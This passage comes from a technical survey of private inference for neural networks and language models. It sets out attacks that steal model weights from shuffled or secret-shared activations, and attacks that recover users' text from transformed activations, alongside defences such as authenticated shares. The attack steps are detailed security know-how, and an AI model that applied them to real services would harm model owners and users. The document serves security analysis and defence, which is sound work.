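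If someone then shuffles the answers so that nobody knows who gave which, the protection becomes stronger. According to the theorem's formula, with 16,384 answers and a δ of one in a million, ε falls from 1 to about 0.17, and the factor of 2.7 falls to 1.19.

In Safhire, each of the layer's outputs corresponds to a person, the noise in the ciphertexts corresponds to the lies, and the server does the shuffling. Biswas and colleagues measured the noise from one step of the computation and found that it looked like a bell curve. They concluded that the outputs already had some local privacy that shuffling could strengthen.

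Kim and Lee raise two objections. One is that the guarantee covers the input, not the model. It makes two inputs hard for an observer to tell apart when the model is fixed, but here the observer is the client, who chose the input and already knows it. To protect the model, the server would need a guarantee that the client cannot tell two models apart when the input is fixed. Kim and Lee describe this as a game in which the client names two models, the server secretly runs one of them, and the client guesses which. If the sorted columns of the two models differ, a client using their attack always guesses correctly, whatever level of input privacy the protocol has.

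The other objection is that the outputs have no local privacy to begin with. Suppose a layer's output is 3 for one input and 4 for another. With noise below one half, the client sees a number between 2.5 and 3.5 for the first input and between 3.5 and 4.5 for the second. If it sees 3.2, the output was certainly 3. Because the two ranges don't overlap, no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ = 1, which allows any leak.

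The same reasoning applies to two models whose weights differ by a single step, so the theorem would still fail if Biswas and colleagues restated it for models. The noise never causes a decryption error because rounding removes it, and for the same reason it hides nothing. They had presented the lack of errors as an advantage, since it meant the scheme could provide privacy without reducing accuracy.

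### Adding more noise

The server could add enough noise to cause errors. Kim and Lee tested this on ResNet-20 by adding random noise to every convolutional layer. The table gives the noise in multiples of γ/2, the most that decryption can correct. The third column shows how often the fingerprint identified the right network among the 20.

| Noise | Average error in the sorted columns | Networks identified | Accuracy |
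|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the limit | 0.11 | 20 of 20 | 82.2% |
| 1,000 times the limit | 1.02 | 1 of 20 | 59.0% |
| 5,000 times the limit | 6.34 | 1 of 20 | 10.1% |

At 100 times the limit, the client can no longer recover the columns exactly, but it can still identify the model every time, and the network classifies as well as before. At 1,000 times the limit, identification is no better than chance, but the network's classification accuracy has fallen by 23 points. At 5,000 times the limit, the network classifies no better than chance among its ten classes.

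Kim and Lee tried levels between 100 and 1,000 times the limit on a deeper network, ResNet-56, but none stopped the attack while leaving accuracy intact. In ResNet-50, accuracy collapsed at only 30 to 70 times the limit, because the errors build up over 53 layers. The accuracies were measured on a few hundred images at most, so the point of collapse is approximate. Kim and Lee's proof guarantees that the fingerprint identifies the right ResNet-20 only up to about 2.7 times the limit, a much smaller range than the experiments suggest.

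A client can also average the noise away by repeating its queries. At 1,000 times the limit, five repetitions reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.38. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so offsetting ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many queries. That might deter a client that pays for each query or has a limited number of them. Kim and Lee tested only adding noise independently to every number in every layer, and a server might do better by adding it more selectively.

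### The revised version of Safhire

Biswas and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, about three months after Kim and Lee posted the attack. The revision does not mention the attack. It still states that the individual columns of the later layers cannot be isolated and that, to the authors' knowledge, no existing attack can exploit values in an unknown order.

However, their account of the privacy theorem has changed considerably. They now stress that the theorem applies only if the outputs already have local privacy, which they have not proved. They add that a guarantee for the model's weights would need further analysis, including of what a client can learn from repeated queries. They also accept that providing the guarantee by design requires the server to add noise large enough to cause decryption errors with non-negligible probability. They thus concede much of Kim and Lee's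 second objection, although the revision keeps an earlier remark that the measured noise shows local privacy empirically.

The revision describes two ways to run Safhire. In exact inference, decryption is error-free and the model's secrecy depends on shuffling alone. In noisy inference, the server adds noise, which gives a formal privacy guarantee but lowers accuracy. Biswas and colleagues leave measuring this trade-off to future work, and suggest that limiting the outputs to a narrower range before adding noise might reduce the amount required. Kim and Lee's noise test gave an early, unfavourable measurement of the trade-off, but it did not include that refinement. All of Safhire's published speeds and accuracies are for exact inference, in which a client can read the sorted columns without error.

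## Shuffled activations in language models and the alignment attack

Private inference systems for language models used shuffling before Safhire did, because nonlinear functions are slow to compute on hidden data. Most of these systems rely on secret sharing, a form of secure multi-party computation that splits every number into two random-looking shares. The number 7 might become 52 and −45. Each of two parties holds one share, so neither knows the original number, but together they can add and multiply shared numbers.

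A linear layer typically takes two rounds of messages this way, while softmax, GELU or normalisation can take dozens. In their 2026 paper on shuffling, Li and colleagues say in one place that the nonlinear layers account for 75% to 90% of running time, and in another that they account for the same share of communication. In *CENTAUR*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that one run of the small language model BERT-base took 881 seconds over a slow connection, including 865 seconds of communication.

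If the client computes the nonlinear functions on unencrypted numbers, each function takes only two rounds, however complicated it is. Shuffling the numbers is meant to keep the model safe when this is done. Shuffling changes the order of the results but not their values, because GELU acts on each number separately, and softmax and normalisation, which combine all the numbers in a vector, keep their outputs in the same order as their inputs. A vector of 768 numbers has 768! possible orders, a figure with 1,885 digits, so the client cannot realistically guess the right one.

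### Who sees the shuffled numbers

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a client, a server and a helper that supplies random numbers in advance. The client computes the nonlinear functions. For softmax and normalisation, the server shuffles the entries within each token's vector, using a different order for each token, and then shuffles the vectors. It also shuffles the final scores for the next token. The client picks a token from the shuffled list and learns which one it is through a lookup under homomorphic encryption. PermLLM takes about three seconds per token for ChatGLM-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters.

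*Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) introduces STIP, which divides the server's role between a developer, who owns the model, and a cloud platform, which runs it. The developer shuffles the rows and columns of the weight matrices once and sends them to the cloud. Each client receives the shuffling orders for the input and output, along with the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The client shuffles the entries of its vectors and sends them to the cloud. Because the cloud runs the shuffled model without encryption, STIP is about as fast as an unprotected service.

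Centaur, a system by Luo et al., also gives the cloud shuffled weights, but it splits the client's data into shares held by the developer and the cloud. At each nonlinear function, the developer sends its share to the cloud, which can then read the shuffled activations and compute the function. Centaur ran 5 to 30 times as fast as three earlier secret-sharing systems and was as accurate as the unprotected model.

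| | PermLLM | STIP | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes the nonlinear functions | The client | The cloud | The cloud |
| Who sees shuffled activations | The client | The cloud | The cloud |
| Who holds shuffled weights | Nobody | The cloud | The cloud |
| What the client sees | Shuffled activations and the chosen token | The final output | The final output |

Researchers disagree about which of these systems expose activations to the client. Li and colleagues say all three do, while Kim and Lee say that their theorem about sorted columns applies to none of them. The protocols support Kim and Lee on STIP and Centaur, because the client sees only the final output.

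PermLLM shuffles both the order of the tokens and the entries within each token's vector, as Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *When Shuffling Fails* by testing PermLLM's public code. Kim and Lee mistakenly say that it shuffles only the order of the tokens, and exclude it for that reason. A better reason to exclude it is that the theorem requires a client that can feed chosen vectors into a layer, and a semi-honest PermLLM client can choose only its text. A malicious client could return any vector in place of a GELU result, which would give it much of the access the theorem requires.

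A client's attack on shuffled activations therefore threatens PermLLM but not STIP or Centaur. In those two systems, the model's secrecy depends on the cloud, which already holds the shuffled weights. The cloud does not need to recover the original order, which Yuan and colleagues argue it cannot guess. Their own correctness theorem states that the shuffled model gives the same answers as the original to anyone who knows the input and output orders.

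A cloud that signed up as a client would receive both orders and the embedding layer. Yuan and colleagues discuss this as a threat to other clients' data but conclude that the weights would remain safe. They also report that the shuffled GPT-2 produced gibberish when they gave it an ordinary prompt. That would be expected if the input was in the wrong order, and it does not show that the weights are useless to a cloud that knows the right order.

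In Centaur, the shuffled weights held by the cloud include the embedding table, so the cloud could apparently run the model without posing as a client. A later version of *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds trusted hardware to protect the weights.

### Lining up two shuffled vectors

Li and colleagues assume a semi-honest client that can choose its prompts and sees the activations of every layer, in a new random order each time. The client wants to solve for the weights of each linear layer from many records of the layer's inputs and outputs, but first it has to put the entries of all these records in the same order.

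Aligning the two vectors would be easy if they were nearly equal, because each entry in one would have an obvious match in the other. But a language model accepts only whole tokens, so the client cannot change its input by a tiny amount.

Rounding errors in secret sharing provide the tiny changes instead. Like CKKS, these systems store fractions as scaled whole numbers and must rescale after each multiplication. If the exact result is 2,893.73, the usual fast protocols return either 2,893 or 2,894 at random. SecretFlow-SPU, an established framework for such computations, keeps 18 binary digits after the point by default, which makes the error about 0.000004.

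If the client sends the same prompt again, these errors spread through the model and make all the activations slightly different. The client is still following the protocol, and the server cannot tell that the prompts are identical because it sees only shares.

Suppose a layer has four activations, and the client receives these lists from two runs of the same prompt, with the differences exaggerated:

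First run: 0.30, 2.50, 0.80, −1.20

Second run: 2.49, −1.21, 0.31, 0.81

The client computes the squared difference between every entry of the first list and every entry of the second:

| First run | 2.49 | −1.21 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.7961 | 2.2801 | 0.0001 | 0.2601 |
| 2.50 | 0.0001 | 13.7641 | 4.7961 | 2.8561 |
| 0.80 | 2.8561 | 4.0401 | 0.2401 | 0.0001 |
| −1.20 | 13.6161 | 0.0001 | 2.2801 | 4.0401 |

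The client then picks one cell in each row and column with the smallest possible total. The four cells of 0.0001 give a total of 0.0004. The next-best choice, which swaps the partners of 0.30 and 0.80, gives 0.5004. The second list, in the order of the first run, is therefore 0.31, 2.49, 0.81, −1.21. The client now has both lists in the same order, though it still does not know which activation belongs to which neuron.

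This is called the assignment problem, and Li and colleagues solve it with the Hungarian algorithm. Because each entry is a single number, sorting both lists and pairing them by rank gives the same minimum. The matching can be wrong when two activations in a vector differ by less than the rounding errors, but this does little damage because the two values are almost the same.

### From aligned vectors to weights

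The client picks one run as the reference and puts the vectors from all the other runs in its order, layer by layer. Let the rows of X be a layer's inputs in their true order and the rows of Y the corresponding outputs, so that Y = XW if there is no bias. The client has XΠ₁ and YΠ₂, where Π₁ and Π₂ are the unknown orders of the reference run. It solves for the weights with

(XΠ₁)⁻¹(YΠ₂) = Π₁⁻¹WΠ₂

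where the inverse is a least-squares one if there are more runs than inputs. The result is the weight matrix W with its rows and columns in a different order.

The client applied GELU to these outputs itself, so the inputs of the next layer are in the same order, Π₂. If V is the next layer's weight matrix, the client recovers Π₂⁻¹VΠ₃. When it runs the two recovered layers one after the other, Π₂ and Π₂⁻¹ cancel. The GELU between them doesn't prevent this, because it acts on each number separately. The copy therefore computes the same function as the original. Alignment lets the client match neighbouring layers, which it can't do with sorted columns alone.

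The calculation is sensitive to small errors because the inputs are almost identical, and the weights must be estimated from the tiny differences between them. If a single input changes by 0.000004, an error of 0.000001 in the output shifts the estimated weight by 0.25. To limit errors in the weights, Li and colleagues use 16 times as many queries as the widest layer has inputs. They also discard directions in which the inputs hardly vary, although this leaves the weights in those directions undetermined.

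### Results on two small models

Li and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and GPT-2 (the 124-million-parameter version). The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2.

At the default precision, at most about 0.5% of the entries in the examined layers were mismatched. The paper reports mismatches under 2% at every precision tried, but two of its figures for Pythia-70m at 14 binary digits are slightly higher, at 2.1% and 2.5%. The recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². Lower precision caused more mismatches, but it sometimes gave more accurate weights because the inputs varied more.

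They estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar for either model, but this assumes the prices of an ordinary commercial service. Private inference needs far more computation, and a provider would presumably charge for it. The number of queries also grows with the model's width. A model whose widest layer has 16,384 inputs would need about 262,000 queries, which would take nine days at PermLLM's speed of three seconds per token.

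To see how well the copies work, Li and colleagues measured their perplexity on text from Wikipedia, where lower is better.

| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Fine-tuning for at most six minutes turned a much weaker copy of GPT-2 into one that scored almost the same as the original. A model that gives equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of about 50,000, so even before fine-tuning, the stolen weights had captured most of GPT-2's ability to predict text.

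The last step, from 47.92 to 21.15, is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on text that resembles the test usually improves any model, including the original. If Li and colleagues used such text, the copy may have made up for its errors by specialising in Wikipedia. They do not name the text, and they did not give the original the same fine-tuning. They also did not fine-tune an untrained model for six minutes, which would have shown how much the training could achieve without the stolen weights. Perplexity also does not measure how closely the copy matches the original, since two models can predict a text equally well while disagreeing about many individual words.

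Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow. They did not test a model the size of ChatGLM-6B, which is nearly 50 times as large as the GPT-2 they attacked. The attack may become more accurate, because much of the error comes from the numerical calculation. They suggest that more precise arithmetic or iterative methods would reduce this error.

PermLLM also hides more than the basic attack assumes. It computes the products of queries and keys on shares, so the client never sees a query or a key. The client can try to solve for the product of the query and key matrices instead, but for GPT-2 that means 589,824 unknowns in each of the twelve attention heads in every block. Li and colleagues did not solve this problem, but they did recover the product of the value and output matrices, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2.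 Against PermLLM, then, the attack exposes a large part of each block but not yet the complete model. A client who knows the other weights might be able to train the missing part to fit the attention scores, but nobody seems to have tried.

### Stopping the alignment

Li and colleagues suggest adding noise as one defence, so that the client makes more matching errors. They expect only partial protection, because too much noise ruins the model's answers. Their results at low precision suggest that a little noise could even help the client steal the model by making the inputs more varied.

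They also suggest keeping normalisation private and letting the client compute only softmax and GELU. Normalisation needs just one inverse square root per vector, so computing it on shares takes much less work than computing softmax or GELU. The client would then be missing either the input or the output of every linear layer. Li and colleagues say this makes it impossible to recover the weights, but they did not test it. It prevents the client from solving for one layer at a time, but the client could still try to train a copy of a longer stretch of the network between two points it can see, as with BlindFed's skipped blocks.

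The server could also use a slower protocol that rounds exactly. Repeating a prompt would then return the same numbers every time and give the client no new equations. A hybrid system built on CKKS could not rely on this defense, because CKKS results always contain small errors, which might be just as useful to the attacker as the rounding errors in secret sharing.

### Recovering the client's text

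Shuffled activations can also reveal the client's data to whoever computes on them. Luo and colleagues tested this risk in Centaur with three methods for reconstructing text from activations. On BERT-large, the most successful method scored 84% for overlap with the original text when the activations were in their true order and 3.9% when they were shuffled, which was no better than on random numbers. Luo and colleagues concluded that shuffling protects the text in practice but acknowledged that it has no theoretical guarantee.

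These three methods did not account for the shuffling. Luo and colleagues also tried to recover the order, without success, but an attacker doesn't need the order to recognise a token. Sorting cancels the shuffle, as it did in Safhire, so the sorted values can be used to identify the token. In models that read from left to right, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who can run the model could therefore try every possible first token, keep the one whose sorted activations match, and move on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes at most 50,000 trials per token, regardless of how many ways the vector can be shuffled.

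According to Kim and Lee, Thomas and colleagues (2025) recovered clients' tokens from the kinds of shuffled activations used in PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. In STIP and Centaur, this would let the cloud read the client's text. In PermLLM as published, the client sees the shuffled activations, so the attack would only recover text the client already has.

### Replacing permutations with richer transforms

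Some newer systems disguise activations with transforms that mix the entries of a vector instead of only reordering them. Sorting does not undo such a transform, but with most nonlinear functions, reversing the transform after applying the function gives the wrong result. Suppose a layer's output is (3, −2), which ReLU should turn into (3, 0). If the server first rotates the vector by 90 degrees, the client receives (2, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it back gives (3, −2) instead of (3, 0).

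*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) presents ConjFormer, a transformer that can run on rotated vectors. Rotation preserves lengths and the products between queries and keys, so attention still works. Normalisation has to change slightly so that it depends only on a vector's length, and ConjFormer has to use a permutation instead of a rotation around GELU. In tests on fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama models, rotation reduced the share of tokens that appeared in an attacker's ten best guesses from over 35% to at most 1.3%, and raised perplexity by only 0.4%. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that the server can still see vector lengths, distances, repeated tokens and attention scores.

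ConjFormer protects the client's text and explicitly does not aim to hide a proprietary model. The client must already have the model's weights, because it fine-tunes a public model, rotates the weights and uploads them.

The same is true of AloePri, a method for large commercial services introduced in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The client secretly reorders the model's vocabulary, then disguises the weights with noise and invertible matrices before sending them to the server. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, AloePri lost at most 3.5% in accuracy, and the attacks Lin and colleagues tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. AloePri may suit a hospital that wants to run an open model on rented machines, but a company that refuses to give clients its model could not use it.

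More complex transforms can also fail if they reuse the same secrets. Language models store the key and value vectors of earlier tokens while generating text, and operators often move these vectors between machines. KV-Cloak protects them in blocks, typically of 16 vectors. It multiplies each block by two secret matrices, adds a marker to one vector, and shuffles the vectors into a new order for every block. A block of 16 has 16! possible orders, as does a BlindFed batch of 16.

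Yi and colleagues defeated KV-Cloak with a prompt that repeats a single token. In the model's first layer, the 16 value vectors in a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker, which leaves 16 possible results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated vectors and reveals the marker, and comparing all 16 then gives one of the two secret matrices. The attacker knows the repeated token's vector because the model is public, and can use it to work out the other matrix.

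With one such calibration for each model, Yi and colleagues recovered every token from 3,000 real prompts on eleven models, though not the order of tokens within a block. When the operator replaced the secrets, recovery with the old calibration fell to 0.4%, but a new calibration restored it to 100%. The attack recovers text, not secret weights, but it suggests that a system using such transforms to hide weights would have to change the transforms often, and that the number of possible orders is a poor measure of security when an attacker can choose the input.

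Rotation could help a server hide its model from the client, but only by disguising the vectors the client normalises. A fresh rotation for every query would prevent the client from aligning the entries of these vectors, much as keeping normalisation private would, but this is untested in these systems. The client would still need the true inputs to GELU, though they could be shuffled. Random masks can hide those inputs too, as in EncFormer, but the two parties then have to compute GELU jointly, which brings back much of the overhead that shuffling was meant to avoid.

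## SEEK and Muse: clients that change what they send back

Several well-known private inference systems, including Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2, hide activations from the client with random masks, as EncFormer does. They use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and secret sharing for the nonlinear ones.

In *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), the server computes a linear layer on the client's ciphertext, subtracts a random mask under encryption, and sends back the result. If an activation is −2 and the mask is 45, the client decrypts −47 and the server keeps 45. These two numbers are shares of −2. The client and server then use their shares in a joint protocol that gives each a new share of ReLU(−2). The client encrypts its new share and sends it to the server, which adds its own share under encryption and computes the next linear layer. They combine their shares only at the end, to reveal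 the final output.

Since the mask is random, the client can't learn anything about the activation from −47. A client that follows the protocol learns only the final output and the network's architecture, so it can't collect the input-output pairs that expose BlindFed and PermLLM. EncFormer proves a guarantee of this kind, but only for semi-honest parties.

### Steering a hidden value

Shares hide a value but don't stop the client from changing it. If the client replaces its share of −47 with −37, the shares add up to 8 instead of −2, so the client has added 10 to a number it cannot see. The server cannot detect this, because −37 looks as random as −47. The client can make such changes before and after every nonlinear step.

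This lets the client switch off a ReLU. The client adds 100 to the hidden −2, ReLU leaves the resulting 98 unchanged, and the client then subtracts the 100. The next layer receives −2, which ReLU would normally have turned into 0. The client can also subtract 100 before the ReLU, which forces the result to 0, and then add any number it likes, so it knows exactly what the next layer receives.

In this example, a ReLU and an output layer with weights 2 and 3 follow the small layer from earlier, which has rows (3, 2) and (1, 5) and bias (1, −2). The client sees only the final score.

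| Input | Added before ReLU | Added after ReLU | Score | What the client works out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | (−100, −100) | (1, 0) | 2 | First output weight: 2 |
| Any | (−100, −100) | (0, 1) | 3 | Second output weight: 3 |
| (0, 0) | (100, −100) | (−100, 0) | 2 | First bias: 2/2 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | (100, −100) | (−100, 0) | 8 | First row, first weight: 8/2 − 1 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | (100, −100) | (−100, 0) | 6 | First row, second weight: 6/2 − 1 = 2 |

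Three more queries, with the two neurons swapped, give the second row and its bias, so the client has recovered eight numbers in eight queries. In a deeper network, the client can start at the output and work backwards, because it can set the input of any layer and has already recovered the layers that follow. If the network returns ten scores, each query gives ten equations, so the client needs about a tenth as many queries.

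### Muse: solving for the weights

Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *MUSE* (2021). They argue that it is unrealistic to assume every client follows the protocol, because a service has one server but many clients, which can easily stay anonymous and have varying incentives. They targeted semi-honest protocols based on secret sharing, including Delphi, Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML and CrypTFlow2.

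The attack shifts the client's shares to cancel the ReLUs, which leaves a system of linear equations. According to Chen and Fan, it needs one query for every n parameters if the network returns n class scores, and the deepest network attacked had ten layers.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with the best output-only attack at the time, from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). Kim and Lee report that the earlier attack took between about 370,000 and 3 million queries for networks of 4,000 to 100,000 parameters. According to the Muse paper, the new attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries, though Lehmkuhl and colleagues' slides give the lower figure as 24.

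The tampering client also recovers the exact weights, not just an equivalent set. It can shift individual activations, which lets it target each hidden neuron separately. This removes the ambiguity in the neurons' order and scale.

### SEEK: an attack that needs only class labels

A server might try to stop Muse's attack by returning only the winning class. Chen and Fan designed SEEK for this case. The client first shifts activations near the end of the network until two classes, say cat and dog, are exactly tied. It can test for a tie with two queries. If a tiny increase in the cat score makes the answer "cat" and a tiny increase in the dog score makes it "dog", the scores are tied.

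The client then uses the tie to measure a hidden activation. Suppose the activation is −2. If the client adds 1 before the ReLU, the output is still 0 and the tie holds. If it adds 3, the output becomes 1 and the tie almost certainly breaks. The client repeatedly halves the range between 1 and 3 until it finds that the tie breaks when it adds more than 2, so the activation is −2.

For a positive activation, such as 4, the client subtracts a number before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. Subtracting 3 leaves 1, which the ReLU keeps, and adding 3 back gives 4 again. Subtracting 5 leaves -1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and adding 5 back gives 5 instead of 4. The result differs from the original activation only when the number subtracted is greater than 4.

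Once the client can measure activations, it sets a layer's inputs to zero to recover the biases. It then sets one input at a time to a known value to recover the weights. In the last layer, labels reveal only the differences between the classes' weights and biases, but only these differences affect which class the model predicts.

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an ImageNet-trained network with 11.7 million parameters. It took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 536 million in total. They summarise the average error as less than 0.03%, but their detailed results give lower average relative errors of 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. Errors don't build up with depth, because the client measures each layer separately.

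At one query per second, 536 million queries would take 17 years. But the client can attack different layers in parallel, so a thousand accounts, each working at that speed, could finish in about six days. If the service returned all 1,000 ImageNet scores, the client would need only about 12,000 queries at Muse's rate. Returning only labels would therefore multiply the number of queries by roughly 46,000. This comparison assumes that Muse's attack still works at 18 layers, where numerical errors may become a problem.

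Chen and Fan compare the attacks as follows.

| Attack | Can the client tamper? | What it sees | Deepest network | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | No | Class scores | 2 layers | About 10 |
| Carlini and colleagues | No | Class scores | 4 layers | About 200 |
| Muse | Yes | Class scores | 10 layers | 1 divided by the number of classes |
| SEEK | Yes | Class label | No fixed limit | About 50 |

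They also considered whether the server could defend itself by shuffling the activations before the nonlinear step. They believed this would make the attack only a constant factor harder, but did not test it.

### Making a changed share detectable

The usual fix is to authenticate the shares. The server picks a secret number, μ, and for every hidden value y the two parties also hold shares of a tag, μy. If arithmetic wraps round at 101 and μ is 37, the tag for 7 is 37 × 7 = 259, which wraps round to 57.

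If the client adds 3 to its share of the value, the value becomes 10, whose correct tag is 370, or 67 after wrapping. The client would have to add 10 to its share of the tag, but it cannot work that out without knowing μ. A blind guess succeeds about once in 101 tries. Real systems use far larger numbers. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) gives 44 bits as a common setting, which reduces the chance to roughly one in trillions.

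In CRISP, the server checks all the tags together just before the end. It multiplies each possible discrepancy by a fresh random number, so the client cannot choose two changes that cancel out. The parties then compute the sum from their shares. If the sum is not zero, the server stops and withholds its share of the final output. Muse's attack and SEEK both depend on seeing how a shift affects that output, so they no longer work.

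Tags pass through a linear layer because W(μy) = μ(Wy), but the server has to compute the layer twice, once for the value and once for the tag. CRISP avoids this because CKKS can encrypt complex numbers, so it stores the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. For the value 7 and μ = 37, the server multiplies 7 + 259i by a weight of 3 and gets 21 + 777i. The new tag is correct, since 777 = 37 × 21.

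Muse computes the nonlinear steps, which are harder, with garbled circuits. The server encrypts a small logic circuit, and the client can evaluate it only with the keys for its input bits. Muse releases those keys only if the client's share matches its tag. Most of the work for this step happens in a preprocessing phase, before the client's input arrives.

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the garbled circuits to reduce the overhead of the tags. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) then moved more of the work out of the circuits, using them only to find the sign of each number. The sign is enough to compute ReLU, which multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is not. CRISP replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, in which each party holds a key that computes its share of a function's result.

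| System | Compared with | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Delphi, semi-honest | Online phase 1.7 to 2.2 times as long, with 1.4 times the traffic |
| SIMC | Muse | At least 4 times as fast overall |
| SIMC 2.0 | SIMC | 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast |
| CRISP | SIMC | 22.4 seconds online instead of 34.5, on a seven-layer network |

Muse's online figures exclude most of its overhead. Its preprocessing took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's and sent 20 times as much data. Xu and colleagues estimate that Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. CRISP cuts SIMC's online traffic on the seven-layer network from 2,244 MB to 136 MB, but its keys must be distributed in a way the client cannot corrupt. Fang and colleagues suggest a semi-trusted dealer, a third party or a separate protocol secure against malicious parties.

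Authentication doesn't help if the protocol leaks activations in some other way. Fang and colleagues warn that combining SIMC with garbled circuits that can be reused for several inputs could let the client learn the inputs and outputs of the nonlinear steps without altering anything. In a test of such a leak, they recovered the weights of a fully connected layer by linear regression, with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

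### What proofs about the input can stop

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about a hidden value without revealing the value. In CRISP, the client uses one to prove that each ciphertext it sends is a valid encryption of a message it knows. This rules out malformed ciphertexts, which might make the server's replies reveal more than they should.

Such a proof doesn't restrict the message itself, so a client can still send an altered activation, or the vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere that Kim and Lee used against Safhire. Kim and Lee note that proofs of well-formed queries could put a system outside the scope of their theorem, but none of the shuffling schemes they examined uses them. To block their attack, the proof would have to restrict the message's contents.

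An image with one bright pixel would pass a proof that every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so that proof would not be enough. For later layers, the client could prove that it computed the new activations correctly from the ones it decrypted. This would stop it from choosing a layer's input freely, but it could still submit unusual images and record the activations it decrypts. Only outside evidence, such as a signature from a trusted scanner, could show that the input is a real medical image.

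CKKS results are also slightly inexact, so a proof would have to accept small differences between the number the client decrypted and the one it sends back. A malicious client could hide deliberate shifts within that tolerance. The alignment attack on language models worked with rounding errors of only a few millionths, so even small shifts might be useful.

### A BlindFed client that alters activations

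The BlindFed client re-encrypts every activation between blocks, so it has the same opportunity to tamper. When the server reveals a block's output, the client can replace the values with any others. It can also shift the masked output of a skipped block, just as a client can shift a share.

The shift lets the client choose the next block's input even after a skipped block. In the earlier example, a mask of 731.6 turned an activation of 2.4 into 734.0. If the client knows the activation from another pass of the same image, it can return 732.6 instead. The server subtracts the mask and passes 1.0 to the next block. If the server then reveals that block's output, the client has both an input it chose and the matching output for a single block, which block sampling was supposed to prevent.

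A client that fills its dataset with copies of one image can send a different chosen input for each copy, because the relative permutations show which output belongs to which input.

BlindFed is still harder to attack than the systems in Muse and SEEK, because the client can alter numbers only between blocks and so cannot cancel the nonlinear steps inside one. But it can simplify attention by returning 577 identical vectors for an image. Attention then mixes identical values and should output almost the same value, whatever the proportions, so it acts as a linear layer on the normalised vector. The client would still have to deal with the normalisations and the quadratic that replaces GELU, and nobody seems to have tried to extract a block this way.

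BlindFed could use tags to detect altered activations, but it could not copy Muse's tags unchanged. A BlindFed client can read many of the activations, and if it saw both 7 and its tag, 259, it could divide 259 by 7 to find μ = 37. The server would have to add a fresh random number to each tag, and its check would have to tolerate CKKS errors. Even if this worked, the client could keep the true activations and train a copy on them.

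### Protecting transformers from tampering

Chen and Fan tested only a convolutional network, but their method should partly carry over to transformers. They suggest pushing the inputs of smooth functions into a range where the function is almost linear, and GELU is almost linear for large positive inputs. In a system that shares attention scores, adding 100 to one score would direct nearly all the attention to a single token. Normalisation would be a greater obstacle, because it rescales whatever the client adds.

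Defences have been slow to reach transformers. In 2025, *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues) still described two-party transformer inference with malicious security as an open challenge. Mosformer uses three servers instead. The model's owner and the client split the weights and the input into shares and distribute them to the servers, which detect tampering as long as at most one server is malicious. The client takes no part in the computation, so it has no activations to alter. But the owner must trust that no two servers will combine their shares, because any two could reconstruct the weights.

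Cheng and colleagues measured the cost on a fast local network by comparing Mosformer with a version that has no checks against tampering.

| Model and input | Online time, without checks | Online time, with checks | Preprocessing, without checks | Preprocessing, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 20 seconds | 59 seconds | 323 seconds | 548 seconds |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | 10 seconds | 39 seconds | 160 seconds | 274 seconds |

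With the checks, running BERT-base, a small model by current standards, on one input requires about 72 GB of traffic, nearly all of it in preprocessing.

In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for models as large as LLaMA2-7B, a conventional system with a trusted dealer would have to distribute up to 563 GB of authenticated keys for each query. Their design, VIGOR-DFA, generates the keys inside a protected module next to each party's graphics processor, so the keys never cross the network. They estimate that inference with BERT-base takes 3.83 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds for the earlier semi-honest design that VIGOR-DFA builds on. Across their models, protection against tampering makes inference take 2.5 to 3.5 times as long.

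These times come from a performance model, not a finished chip. The modules also have access to the private inputs, so both parties have to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that, inside such a module, function secret sharing adds no formal confidentiality over computing the nonlinear functions directly.

Chen and Fan point to full encryption with bootstrapping as another remedy, because the client never handles intermediate values that it could alter. The fully encrypted Llama-3-8B described earlier processed 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one graphics processor, while Mosformer needs about 607 seconds, including preprocessing, to run the much smaller BERT-base on three ordinary servers.

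## Decrypting nothing on the way: FELID and HE-OFT

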